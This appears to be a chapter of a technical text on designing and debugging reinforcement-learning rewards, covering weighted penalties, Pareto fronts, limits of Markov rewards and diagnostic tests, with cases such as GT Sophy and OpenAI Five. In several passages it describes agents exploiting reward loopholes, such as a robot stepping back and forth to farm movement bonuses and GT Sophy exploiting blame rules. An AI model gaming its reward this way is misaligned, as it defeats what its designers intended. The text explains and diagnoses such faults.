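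In a separate test, Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers later caused many collisions and scored moderately. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and weren't competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results on both collisions and score. If the team had looked only at the reward, it could have blamed either of the first two results on a badly chosen collision penalty.

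The goal also changed after GT Sophy reached champion level. Wurman told Digital Trends that Polyphony Digital wanted the agent to be a model of good racing style for the commercial release. The agent had sometimes put two wheels on the grass, which the rules allowed, so the team changed it to stay between the lines more.

### OpenAI Five gets a reward right early

OpenAI had a much easier time with the reward for OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning alone gives the agent very little information about which decisions were good.

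*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 weighted reward terms, including gold, experience, health, deaths and damage to buildings. The team wrote the reward at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes when new versions came out. In April 2019, after ten months of training, the system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

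Some of the weights look wrong in isolation. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6, although kills are usually good. The agent also gains gold and experience from a kill, which other terms reward heavily, so the negative weight only reduces the total. Three participants in the Lunar Lander study chose the wrong sign for a term and failed. Here the negative sign was deliberate, but a designer could tell that only by adding up all the rewards for a kill.

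Berner and colleagues also changed how the reward terms combined. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so if both teams gather gold equally fast, their average reward from gold is zero. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. After 45 minutes, a unit of gold counts for about a tenth of what it did at the start.

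The extra terms mainly helped the agent learn faster. When the researchers removed them in a smaller experiment, the agent still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, although it needed far more experience. The reward for winning was therefore enough, at least up to that level of play.

### What separated the projects

These cases aren't a representative sample, so they can suggest what makes tuning hard but not how often it fails. Successful agents get published, while teams that gave up on tuning mostly appear in papers about what they used instead. Roy and colleagues ran their grid searches to argue for constraints, and engineers working on the Crusher off-road vehicle and Stanford's aerobatic helicopter turned to demonstrations.

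Conflict between reward terms explains the difference better than the number of terms does. OpenAI Five had 21 terms and needed little adjustment, while 343 attempts failed with Ubisoft's three penalties. Gold, experience and healthy heroes all help a Dota team win, so an agent that pursues one too eagerly is usually still doing something useful. But avoiding lava can mean taking a longer route, and avoiding collisions can mean letting an opponent pass. The Ubisoft searches provide the clearest evidence because the task and algorithm stayed the same. The marker requirement caused no trouble, but success became rare once the researchers added lava.

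A clear task metric helps, but it isn't enough. OpenAI could count wins, and Sony AI had race results and experienced players who could recognise bad driving. Game developers who have to judge whether an agent is fun have a harder job. But the Ubisoft team had the clearest metric of all, with exact percentages for every requirement, and could use it only to confirm that each run had failed. The designers knew how often the character should be in lava, but they had to set a penalty for each step there, and they couldn't tell from the metric which penalty would produce that rate.

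Large budgets let teams recover from mistakes. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, but Sony AI had access to more than 1,000 and could explore several ideas in parallel. OpenAI developed a way to carry a trained network over to a changed game, model or reward, and used it more than 20 times instead of restarting training.

What a team changes between runs matters more than the number of runs. A grid search fixes every setting in advance, so the 343rd run uses nothing learned from the first 342. Sony AI's designers saw that their agents were timid because they were penalized for other drivers' mistakes, and later that the agents were exploiting the rules about blame. In response, they changed the penalty terms, and they also improved the training opponents and the information the agent received about nearby cars. Popov and colleagues added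 a reward term and, separately, changed where episodes began. Neither team reports solving its problem by changing the weights alone.

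## When can no choice of weights produce the wanted behaviour?

A coarse grid can skip over good penalties, so the 343 failed runs at Ubisoft don't prove that none existed. But in some cases a designer can prove that no weights will work. The wanted behaviour may be a compromise that no weighted sum ranks first, the reward may leave out something the designer cares about, or the goal may depend on more than the agent's current state and action.

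### A compromise that never comes first

Suppose a robot can follow any of three policies. Its violation rate is the share of steps on which it breaks a rule, and the designer will accept a rate of at most 0.05.

| Policy | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A (reckless) | 10 | 0.30 |
| B (timid) | 6 | 0 |
| C (compromise) | 6.4 | 0.05 |

The designer wants C, because A breaks the limit and B earns less. The reward includes a penalty, so each policy scores its return minus w times its violation rate. A outscores C when

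10 − 0.30w > 6.4 − 0.05w, which means w < 14.4

and B outscores C when

6 > 6.4 − 0.05w, which means w > 8

Every number is below 14.4 or above 8, so C never comes first. These are the scores at five weights:

| w | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 6 | 6.15 | A |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 5.9 | A |
| 13 | 6.1 | 6 | 5.75 | A |
| 14 | 5.8 | 6 | 5.7 | B |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 5.4 | B |

The best policy switches from A to B at a penalty weight of w = 4/0.3, or about 13.3. Raising the weight from 13 to 14 cuts violations from 30% to zero and the return from 10 to 6. Weights in between produce the same two policies, A at 13.25 and B at 13.5, and halving the interval further only locates the switch more precisely.

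GT Sophy's designers saw the same two extremes but fixed the problem while keeping the weighted sum, so you can't tell the cause from this symptom.

A small improvement in C would change the result. If C returned 7, it would come first at any weight between 12 and 20, and most designers would soon find it. If it returned 6.7, it would come first only between 13.2 and 14. A grid as coarse as Ubisoft's would probably miss that range, and the designer couldn't tell from the failed search whether the range was narrow or didn't exist.

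### The shape of the achievable set

A graph shows why C loses for every w. Each policy is a point, with its violation rate on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. For a given w, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope w. Sliding this line upwards raises the score, so the best policy is the last point it touches. That is B when the line is steep and A when it is shallow. At C's violation rate of 0.05, the line joining A and B is at a return of 6.67, which is 0.27 above C. A sliding line of any slope w therefore passes C before it reaches at least one of A and B.

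C is nevertheless efficient, or Pareto-optimal, among the three policies, because neither of the others matches it on both measures. The efficient points together form the Pareto front. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it is convex, meaning that it has no dents like the one that holds C. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) raises the problem for reinforcement learning and provides three test problems with known fronts. Scalarisation here means combining several objectives into one number. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) still describes it as widely used and often inaccurate at tracing the front.

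Weights can be awkward to set even on a front without dents. Das and Dennis also explained that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results because of the link between each weight and the slope of the front. Suppose the best return available at violation rate v is 10√v. With a weight of w on violations, the policy that maximises 10√v − wv has v = 25/w², so weights of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give violation rates of 25%, 6.3%, 2.8%, 1.6% and 1%. The first increase of 10 lowers the rate by almost 19 percentage points and the last by about half a point. But every limit has a weight that meets it exactly, such as 22.4 for a limit of 5%, so a designer who kept tuning would find it.

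### What randomising changes

The robot has another option. If it follows A in one episode out of six and B in the other five, its average return is

(10 + 5 × 6) / 6 = 6.67

and its average violation rate is 0.30/6 = 0.05. This mix meets the limit and earns more than C. By changing the share of episodes in which it follows A, the robot can reach any point on the line between A and B.

Mixing policies in this way fills in every dent, so the set of points that randomised policies can achieve is convex. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses such mixtures to build efficient policies from deterministic ones. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) gives an algorithm that traces the front by moving between neighbouring corners.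 *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that every efficient randomised policy is optimal for some set of positive weights.

By that proof, the designer could find a weight that makes the mix optimal, but that weight would not ensure that the robot chooses it. Only a policy at a corner can be the only optimum, and the mix lies partway along a flat side. It is optimal only at w = 13.3, where A, B and every mix of the two score 6. At that weight, being reckless in one episode out of six scores the same as being reckless in all six, and any small error in w makes A or B the only optimum.

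A designer might also have good reason to dislike the mix. A delivery robot that drives recklessly one day in six meets the limit on average but breaks it badly on that day. A designer who prefers C's steady 5% cares about something that return and average violation rate don't measure.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol task in which even the only suitable weights fail to produce the wanted behaviour. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives each of the three places a third of the time.

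Now let a weighted sum pay 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent earns most by returning to base as often as possible. It spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions.
- If either weight is above 1, the agent earns most by staying for good in a region with the higher weight.
- If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent earns most by never visiting the region with the lower weight.
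- If both weights are exactly 1, the agent earns 1 on every step whatever it does.

Only in the last case is tossing a coin optimal, and there it ties with every other policy, including sitting in one region forever.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An ordinary reward-maximisation problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a problem with constraints often has none, as Roy and colleagues also point out. If every solution to the constrained problem randomises, any fixed reward that makes one optimal also ties it with a deterministic policy that isn't a solution.

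This is most likely to cause trouble when the agent has a few distinct options, such as cutting across forbidden ground or going around. A car that can vary its speed smoothly may have a curved front like the one in the square-root example, where each limit has its own weight. Lava at Ubisoft could have created the kind of gap that hides C, but the grid searches can't distinguish this from a narrow range of good penalties.

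### Missing terms

A weighted sum also fails if its terms don't register the difference between good and bad behaviour. Let F₁(π) be the average discounted total of the first reward term over an episode under policy π, and define F₂(π) to Fₙ(π) in the same way. The policy's expected return is then

w₁F₁(π) + w₂F₂(π) + … + wₙFₙ(π)

If two policies have the same totals for every term, they have the same return under all possible weights.

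Suppose the delivery robot has two ten-move routes that avoid the new floor, and one of them passes within inches of people at work. The robot's reward has terms for arriving, for moves and for forbidden cells. Without discounting, both routes return w₁ + 10w₂ whatever the weights, so the route the trained robot takes depends on chance in training. A designer who sees the robot take the route away from people after changing a weight may credit the change, then find that the next training run produces the other route.

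The situation is worse if the considerate route takes 12 moves, because it then does worse on one term and no better on the others. Any penalty for moving therefore favours the route past the workers. Making w₂ positive would favour 12 moves over 10, but it would favour wandering until time runs out even more.

Similarly, no weight on Sony AI's first collision penalty could make it distinguish GT Sophy ramming another car from another car ramming GT Sophy.

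A new term can also make a hidden compromise reachable. In the earlier example, suppose that policy A breaks the rule on 30% of steps in every episode and policy C on exactly 5%. The designer replaces the old penalty with one that subtracts u from any episode whose violation rate exceeds 5%. A now scores 10 − u, B scores 6 and C scores 6.4. At any u above 3.6, C beats A, B and the mix of the two, which scores 6.67 − u/6. Since this range has no upper limit, the designer hardly needs to tune u.

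In the notation of the reward design problem, the set of candidate rewards 𝓡 had no satisfactory member until the designer added the term, so more runs, a finer grid or a better optimiser would not have helped. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same argument about proposals to have a flexible system choose an advanced AI's reward from a large family of candidates. If every candidate leads to dangerous behaviour, he writes, the family is a "100-dimensional snake pit", however sophisticated the system that chooses. Byrnes accepts that a good reward may have settings that people can find only by trial and error, but he argues that someone first has to find a family with good members. This follows logically, whether or not he is right in his further claim that the families now on offer contain none.

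### Goals that depend on more than the current step

The penalty for exceeding 5% in an episode depends on what the robot did earlier, unlike a penalty for each forbidden step. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are goals that no Markov reward can express, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

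In one of their examples, with lamps added to make it concrete, a robot walks back and forth between two rooms. On each visit it leaves the room's lamp on or off, and its state records only which room it is in. The designer wants the robot to keep exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. Let a₁ be the return the robot collects in room 1 if it always leaves that lamp on, and a₀ the return if it always leaves it off. Let b₁ and b₀ be the corresponding returns for room 2.

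| Room 1 | Room 2 | Wanted? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | a₁ + b₀ |
| Off | On | Yes | a₀ + b₁ |
| On | On | No | a₁ + b₁ |
| Off | Off | No | a₀ + b₀ |

The returns of the two wanted policies always add up to a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, and so do the returns of the two unwanted ones. If each wanted policy returned more than each unwanted policy, the wanted pair would have the larger total. But the totals are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works.

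In another example from Abel and colleagues, a robot on a grid may choose any direction but should always move in that direction. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest.

Researchers tested how common it is for a goal to be one that no reward function can express. They generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each configuration of a tiny environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. The experiment shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't show how often designers meet it, because real goals aren't random sets of policies.

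For a small environment that the designer knows completely, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues express the question as a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The reward must give all the acceptable policies the same return, and give less to every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. Solving the programme either finds such a reward or shows that none exists. On real projects, designers seldom have an exact model of the environment or a list of every acceptable policy, so they need tests that work from observed behaviour.

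The designer can avoid the lamp problem by picking one lamp. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward exists for any single deterministic policy. The designer can give the robot a reward of 1 whenever it does what that policy would do. But the designer must then know the right action in every state, and so wouldn't need reinforcement learning to find it.

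Skalse and Abate also argue that a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly as well as make the right policy optimal, because training on a hard task rarely finds the optimum. By this stricter standard, they prove that if a designer ranks policies by some combination of several returns, a matching Markov reward exists only when a weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. "Earn as much as possible while keeping violations under the limit" has no matching reward except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or none can. The same is true of setting strict priorities among the returns, or judging a policy by the lowest of its returns.

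The theorem implies that a designer cannot fix the problem by keeping the same states and replacing the weighted sum with a more elaborate formula for each step. Under the theorem's standard, however, the reward must rank even two terrible robots in the right order, and a designer who needs only one acceptable robot may not care about that.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a policy that always returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve to the return, such as its logarithm, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward generally can't reproduce such a curve. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns can differ only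 in scale and by an added constant. There may be exceptions in environments where enough of those sequences are impossible, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail.

They also consider instructions about what the agent could do. A designer might tell the delivery robot that it must always be able to get back to its starting point. If the designer knows the building, a reward can penalise every cell the robot can't get back from, such as the bottom of a one-way ramp. The same list of cells would be wrong in another building, and no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in all environments at once.

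### What a richer state can restore

These results appear to refute the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They begin with someone's preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is the full record of what an agent observed and did.

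Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.
- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

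If preferences meet these conditions, every history has a utility u, and the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility. These rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, and add up to the utility of the whole history. A reward that can depend on the entire past is therefore enough to represent the preferences. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which limits how earlier events can affect preferences about later ones.

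*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes the completeness condition because it excludes goals that a person can't compare or measure on one scale. In practice, though, many of the problems in the last section arise because the agent's state leaves out information the reward needs. The lamp problem disappears if the state also records how the robot left the other lamp. The reward can then be 1 whenever the two lamps differ and 0 otherwise.

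Bowling and colleagues describe a similar repair for risk-averse objectives. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the number it did not receive first, its total is exactly 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total. The agent can guarantee that total only if it remembers the first number, and adding that number to the state is enough.

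Storing a running count of violations helps enforce a limit on them. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and lowers the reward once that cost exceeds the limit. A designer could use this method to implement the penalty u that made policy C the best.

Remembering complete histories is usually impractical because their number grows exponentially with their length, as Abel and colleagues stress. A delivery robot on a floor of 100 cells with four moves has 400 combinations of state and action, but more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves.

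A count adds far fewer states, but it still adds some. If the robot may touch forbidden ground four times, the count has six values, 0 to 4 and "over the limit", so the 100 states become 600. With three such limits, there are 21,600. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each state, but it still has to learn how to behave at each count, and some counts may rarely come up in training.

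The penalty also arrives late, on the step that takes the count over the limit, although the earlier violations contributed just as much. Its size can also cause problems. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method whose reward becomes minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowance. The paper's own method instead rewards the change in a potential that depends on the count, which keeps the reward bounded and makes it possible to prove limits on the total violation.

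A count within each episode can't express a limit on the average over many episodes. Under the 5% limit, the designer prefers B to A. But if the robot will follow B in five episodes out of six regardless, and the designer chooses the policy only for the remaining one, choosing A gives a return of 6.67 and meets the 5% limit exactly, while choosing B gives 6. The designer now prefers A. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can rank policies as this designer does, even if it depends on everything that happens in an episode. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example, and another in which a limit on an average violates continuity.

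Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weights change. They add the weights to the agent's state and train it to act well under any set of weights. While the agent operates, an algorithm raises the weight on any region it has neglected and lowers the weight on any region it has visited more than required, so each weight reflects the accumulated shortfall. In a larger patrol task, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs. The algorithm has to keep adjusting the weights for as long as the agent is in use, because the policy the agent is following at any moment may be one that would break the requirements if it continued.

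## How can a designer tell what is at fault?

Even without proof that no weights will work, a designer can test the reward against recorded or imagined behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with a chapter on debugging, warns that the same symptom can come from a badly defined problem, the algorithm, the code or the evaluation. It advises finding the cause before changing the algorithm.

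A designer can work through these questions roughly in order of cost. The first three need no new training.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task metric rise along with the training reward? | Keep training | Suspect the reward if only the reward rises, and learning if neither does |
| Does the reward rank a good run above the agent's run? | Suspect learning | Suspect the reward |
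| Do any weights agree with people's comparisons? | Change the weights | Recheck the answers, then change the terms |
| Does a sweep of the weights produce behaviour between the extremes? | Keep tuning | Suspect the form |
| Does the reward also work in new environments? | Keep it | Look for what it assumes about the old ones |

A designer can answer the first question from the training logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training language models with reinforcement learning, describes the reward as the most under-suspected cause of failed runs. The sign it gives is a training reward that rises while the task metric falls. A flat metric is weaker evidence. For example, the Lego robot's reward rose as it learned to grasp, long before it could stack anything.

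### Score a good run and a bad one

When a helicopter controller lands more roughly than a human pilot, Ng (2022) suggests in *Machine Learning Yearning* comparing the returns of the two landings. If the pilot's return is higher, the reward ranks the landings correctly and the algorithm has failed to find the better one, so the designer should work on learning. Otherwise the designer should work on the reward. The pilot only has to land better than the agent for this test to work. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator first, which is at fault if the controller flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter.

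This test separates two of the earlier cases. Stacking the Lego bricks earned more reward than anything the failing robot did, so the stacking reward was adequate and the problem was in learning. In Hungry Thirsty, staying at the water earned more than even a lucky trip to the food, so better learning would only have made the agent stay there more reliably.

"Learning" here covers more than the algorithm. *What Broke & Why* lists five causes of failure besides the reward: the data, the evaluation, the connections between pieces of software, the infrastructure and the settings. For example, a language model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

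When two explanations remain, the designer can make a change that should help under only one of them. *FARL* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing and diagnosing agents, gives the example of a robot that touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. The reward may encourage the robot to approach the object but not to keep hold of it, or the robot's observations may make it hard to learn where the target is. Changing the reward should make the robot hold on for longer if the reward is at fault, while changing the observations should make it move more directly towards the target if they are the problem.

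The designer has to score runs exactly as the algorithm does. Knox notes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that self-driving agents often act every tenth of a second. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away then counts for 10% of its value, and one a minute away counts for almost nothing. A completed drive could therefore rank first by its undiscounted total but not by the discounted total the agent maximises. Some algorithms also clip large rewards. If the limits are −1 and 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes a penalty of 1.

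A single test can also mislead, because a reckless run may end well by chance. Ng recommends repeating the test on many failures and counting how often each cause appears.

The test also has a serious weakness, because it can miss a faulty reward when the agent is only partly trained. Suppose the delivery robot that earns a bonus of 1 for each move towards the goal is half-trained. It gets stuck against a wall after three moves, for a return of 3. The straight route has a return of 16, so the reward ranks the two correctly and the designer works on improving the training. The better-trained robot then discovers that it can earn more than 16 by stepping back and forth.

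Once the agent has found such a loophole, the designer can confirm it by taking a run that contains the bad behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the two returns, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests. If the robot steps back and forth ten times and then goes straight to the goal, the return is 26. Without the back-and-forth steps, the return is 16, so those steps add 10.

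### Check cases with an obvious answer

Designers can also score imagined runs before training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving, 10 of which it examines in detail. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What the review found |
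|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 rewards encouraged particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane |
| Wrong ranking of runs | 7 of 9 ranked crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 favoured driving over staying parked even at crash rates far above a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | No blatant ones, perhaps because trial and error had removed them |
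| Missing terms | All 10 left out something important |
| Overlapping terms | No count; an example is penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process had started with a linear reward and adjusted it this way |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox illustrates the wrong ranking with a car that earns 1 on each of four steps and loses 1 when it crashes on the fifth. Its return is 3, while a parked car's is 0. Any crash penalty above 4 would reverse the order, so the fault is in the weights.

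The risk check asks how often a car could crash before it would do better to stay parked. Suppose that completing a 10 km trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing halfway returns −50. If p is the share of trips that the car completes, driving and parking come out equal when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The car then completes five trips for each crash, or 55 km of driving including the half trip. A car that crashes every 60 km would therefore earn more by driving than by staying parked. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of about 1,000,000. The strictest of the nine published rewards would favour driving even by a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by the review's rough estimate.

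The review accepts that such a large penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move, but treats this as a learning problem. It suggests starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. So a car that refuses to move doesn't by itself show that the penalty is wrong.

Some of these findings depend on the review's own judgement of which terms a driving reward needs. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The review also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, so some agents may have been maximising a discounted total that ranked the runs differently.

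### Look for weights that fit people's comparisons

Raising a penalty may correct one ranking and spoil another, so the designer needs to know whether any weights satisfy all the comparisons at once. For each pair of runs, let d be the list of differences between them, one for each reward term, counting the preferred run minus the rejected one. A weighted sum agrees with the person if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0

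Each comparison rules out half of all possible weights. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that the remaining weights form a convex region. A linear programme can find a point in that region or show that it is empty. The programme can require each sum to be at least 1, rather than just positive, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any ranking.

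Suppose a delivery robot's reward counts deliveries and units of battery charge left at the end of the day, and a person compares three pairs of runs:

| Preferred run compared with rejected run | Difference | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One more delivery, same charge | (1, 0) | w₁ > 0 |
| One fewer delivery, one more unit of charge | (−1, 1) | w₂ > w₁ |
| Same deliveries, one less unit of charge | (0, −1) | w₂ < 0 |

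The requirements contradict each other. The three differences add up to (0, 0), so under any weights their scores add up to zero and can't all be positive. Gordan's theorem, a result about linear inequalities, guarantees a proof like this whenever no weights fit: some of the differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero. Those differences show the designer which comparisons to look at.

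Here, the designer might find that the person preferred the run with less charge because the robot took a longer route around people at work. Suppose the designer adds a term for keeping clear of people, and it is 1 higher in that run and the same for both runs in each of the other pairs. The differences become (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the preferred run the higher reward in every pair.

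But the person may have clicked on the wrong run. Reversing that answer changes (0, −1) to (0, 1), and weights of 1 and 2 then work without a new term. The programme gives the same result for a mislabelled comparison as for a missing term, so the designer should ask the person again before restructuring. If someone mislabels 5% of comparisons on average, a set of 100 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one mistake.

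Disagreement between people can also make the comparisons impossible to fit. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, consider majority votes, which can form a cycle: most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The differences in reward around a cycle add up to zero whatever terms the reward contains, so adding a term can't help. A new term could help in the robot example because the three comparisons involved six different runs.

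Even when the preferences come from one consistent person and no feature is missing, a term may have the wrong shape. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three options whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A weight on that feature can produce only two of the six possible orders, and neither puts the middle option first. If the feature is a car's speed and the person prefers a moderate speed, the designer needs a term for the distance from that speed.

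An optimisation programme can measure how far a weighted sum falls short. It gives each option its own adjustment and minimises the total size of the adjustments. If the total is zero, suitable weights exist. If the total is positive, suitable weights may still exist, because the programme limits the size of the weights and may require a larger gap between options than weights within that limit can produce.

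Physical corrections can also indicate a missing term. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) had people push a robot arm to correct its movement, then estimated how well each feature in the robot's model explained each push. The estimates were close to zero when the push concerned a feature the model lacked. A clumsy push could also score low, so a consistent pattern of low scores is stronger evidence of a missing feature than a single one.

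Finding weights that fit the comparisons is weaker evidence than it sounds, especially when there are few comparisons. The Lunar Lander study had 15 comparisons and eight weights. A standard counting formula implies that, with those numbers, some choice of weights would fit random answers about 60% of the time, assuming the differences between the compared options have no special pattern. The designer should therefore keep some comparisons back and check the weights against them.

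This matters particularly for Shi and Knox's own method, which chooses each question so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining region of weights. Either answer leaves some weights available, so the answers can never contradict each other, even if the reward has the wrong terms.

The designer should also fix the sign of any weight whose sign is certain. Some weights rank the compromise policy C from the last section above the reckless and timid policies, but they reward violations and penalise the return.

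### Measure partial agreement

With real comparisons, a perfect fit may be too much to ask, but the trajectory alignment coefficient gives credit for a partial one. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient as

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

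In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A fourth option, a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, returns 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a sensible person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If a crash returned −90, the gamble would average 0 and tie with staying parked, and the score would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. Any larger penalty gives a score of 1, so tuning is enough here.

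Adding a potential-based shaping term or multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The score also doesn't require a large sample. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200.

Practitioners chose and tuned rewards better when they could see the score, but a high score can hide a serious fault because every pair counts equally. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, so a reward that misranks only one pair, putting a crash above staying parked, still scores 64/66, or 0.97. The designer should look at the pairs in Q as well as the score.

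Good agreement doesn't guarantee good training either. Muslimani and colleagues used a smoothed version of the coefficient to fit the eight Lunar Lander weights to all 148 comparisons. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the default reward. The default reward uses the same terms, so the form was adequate, but fitting to the comparisons didn't produce weights that worked reliably.

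### Read a sweep of the weights

If the agent switches from reckless to timid as a penalty rises, without any intermediate behaviour, the weighted sum may be unable to select the compromise. The designer can test this by training more agents at penalties between the last that produced reckless behaviour and the first that produced timid behaviour. If an intermediate behaviour appears, the designer only needed to tune the penalty more finely. If none appears, each further run makes it more likely that the weighted sum is at fault, though a range of good weights too narrow for the runs to have found could still exist.

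If the designer has a recording of an acceptable compromise, they can work out more of what is at fault by arithmetic. The calculation that ruled out every penalty for policy C used only the returns and violation rates of three policies and required no further training.

Sudden switches can also come from how the agent learns, since one that drives poorly may earn the most by holding back, or from luck if there is only one run per weight. To test for these causes, the designer can start an agent from the compromise behaviour, perhaps by training it to copy a demonstration, and then continue training it on the original reward with an intermediate penalty. If the agent drifts to an extreme while its return rises, the reward favours that extreme. If it keeps to the compromise and earns more than the earlier agents did, those agents had failed to find the compromise.

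### Try the reward somewhere new

A reward can pass all these tests in one environment and fail in another, as the Hungry Thirsty rewards did when food and water moved to opposite corners. Knox gives a simpler example. In a grid, a designer could subtract 1 from the agent's reward for every step until it reaches the goal, or only for steps that don't lead towards the goal. Both rewards can produce the shortest route. But if the second reward uses a fixed list of the right move for each cell, it will lead the agent to the old location after the goal moves. The penalty for every step still works because it depends only on the time taken to reach the goal.

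An agent may perform poorly in a new environment because its policy learned habits that suit only the old one, even if the reward is sound. To check, the designer can retrain the agent in the new environment with the same reward. If it then does well, the reward was adequate there. If it still fails, the designer can use the reward to score a good run and the agent's run in the new environment. Comparing the scores shows whether to suspect the reward or the learning process.

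### Behaviour that nobody has recorded

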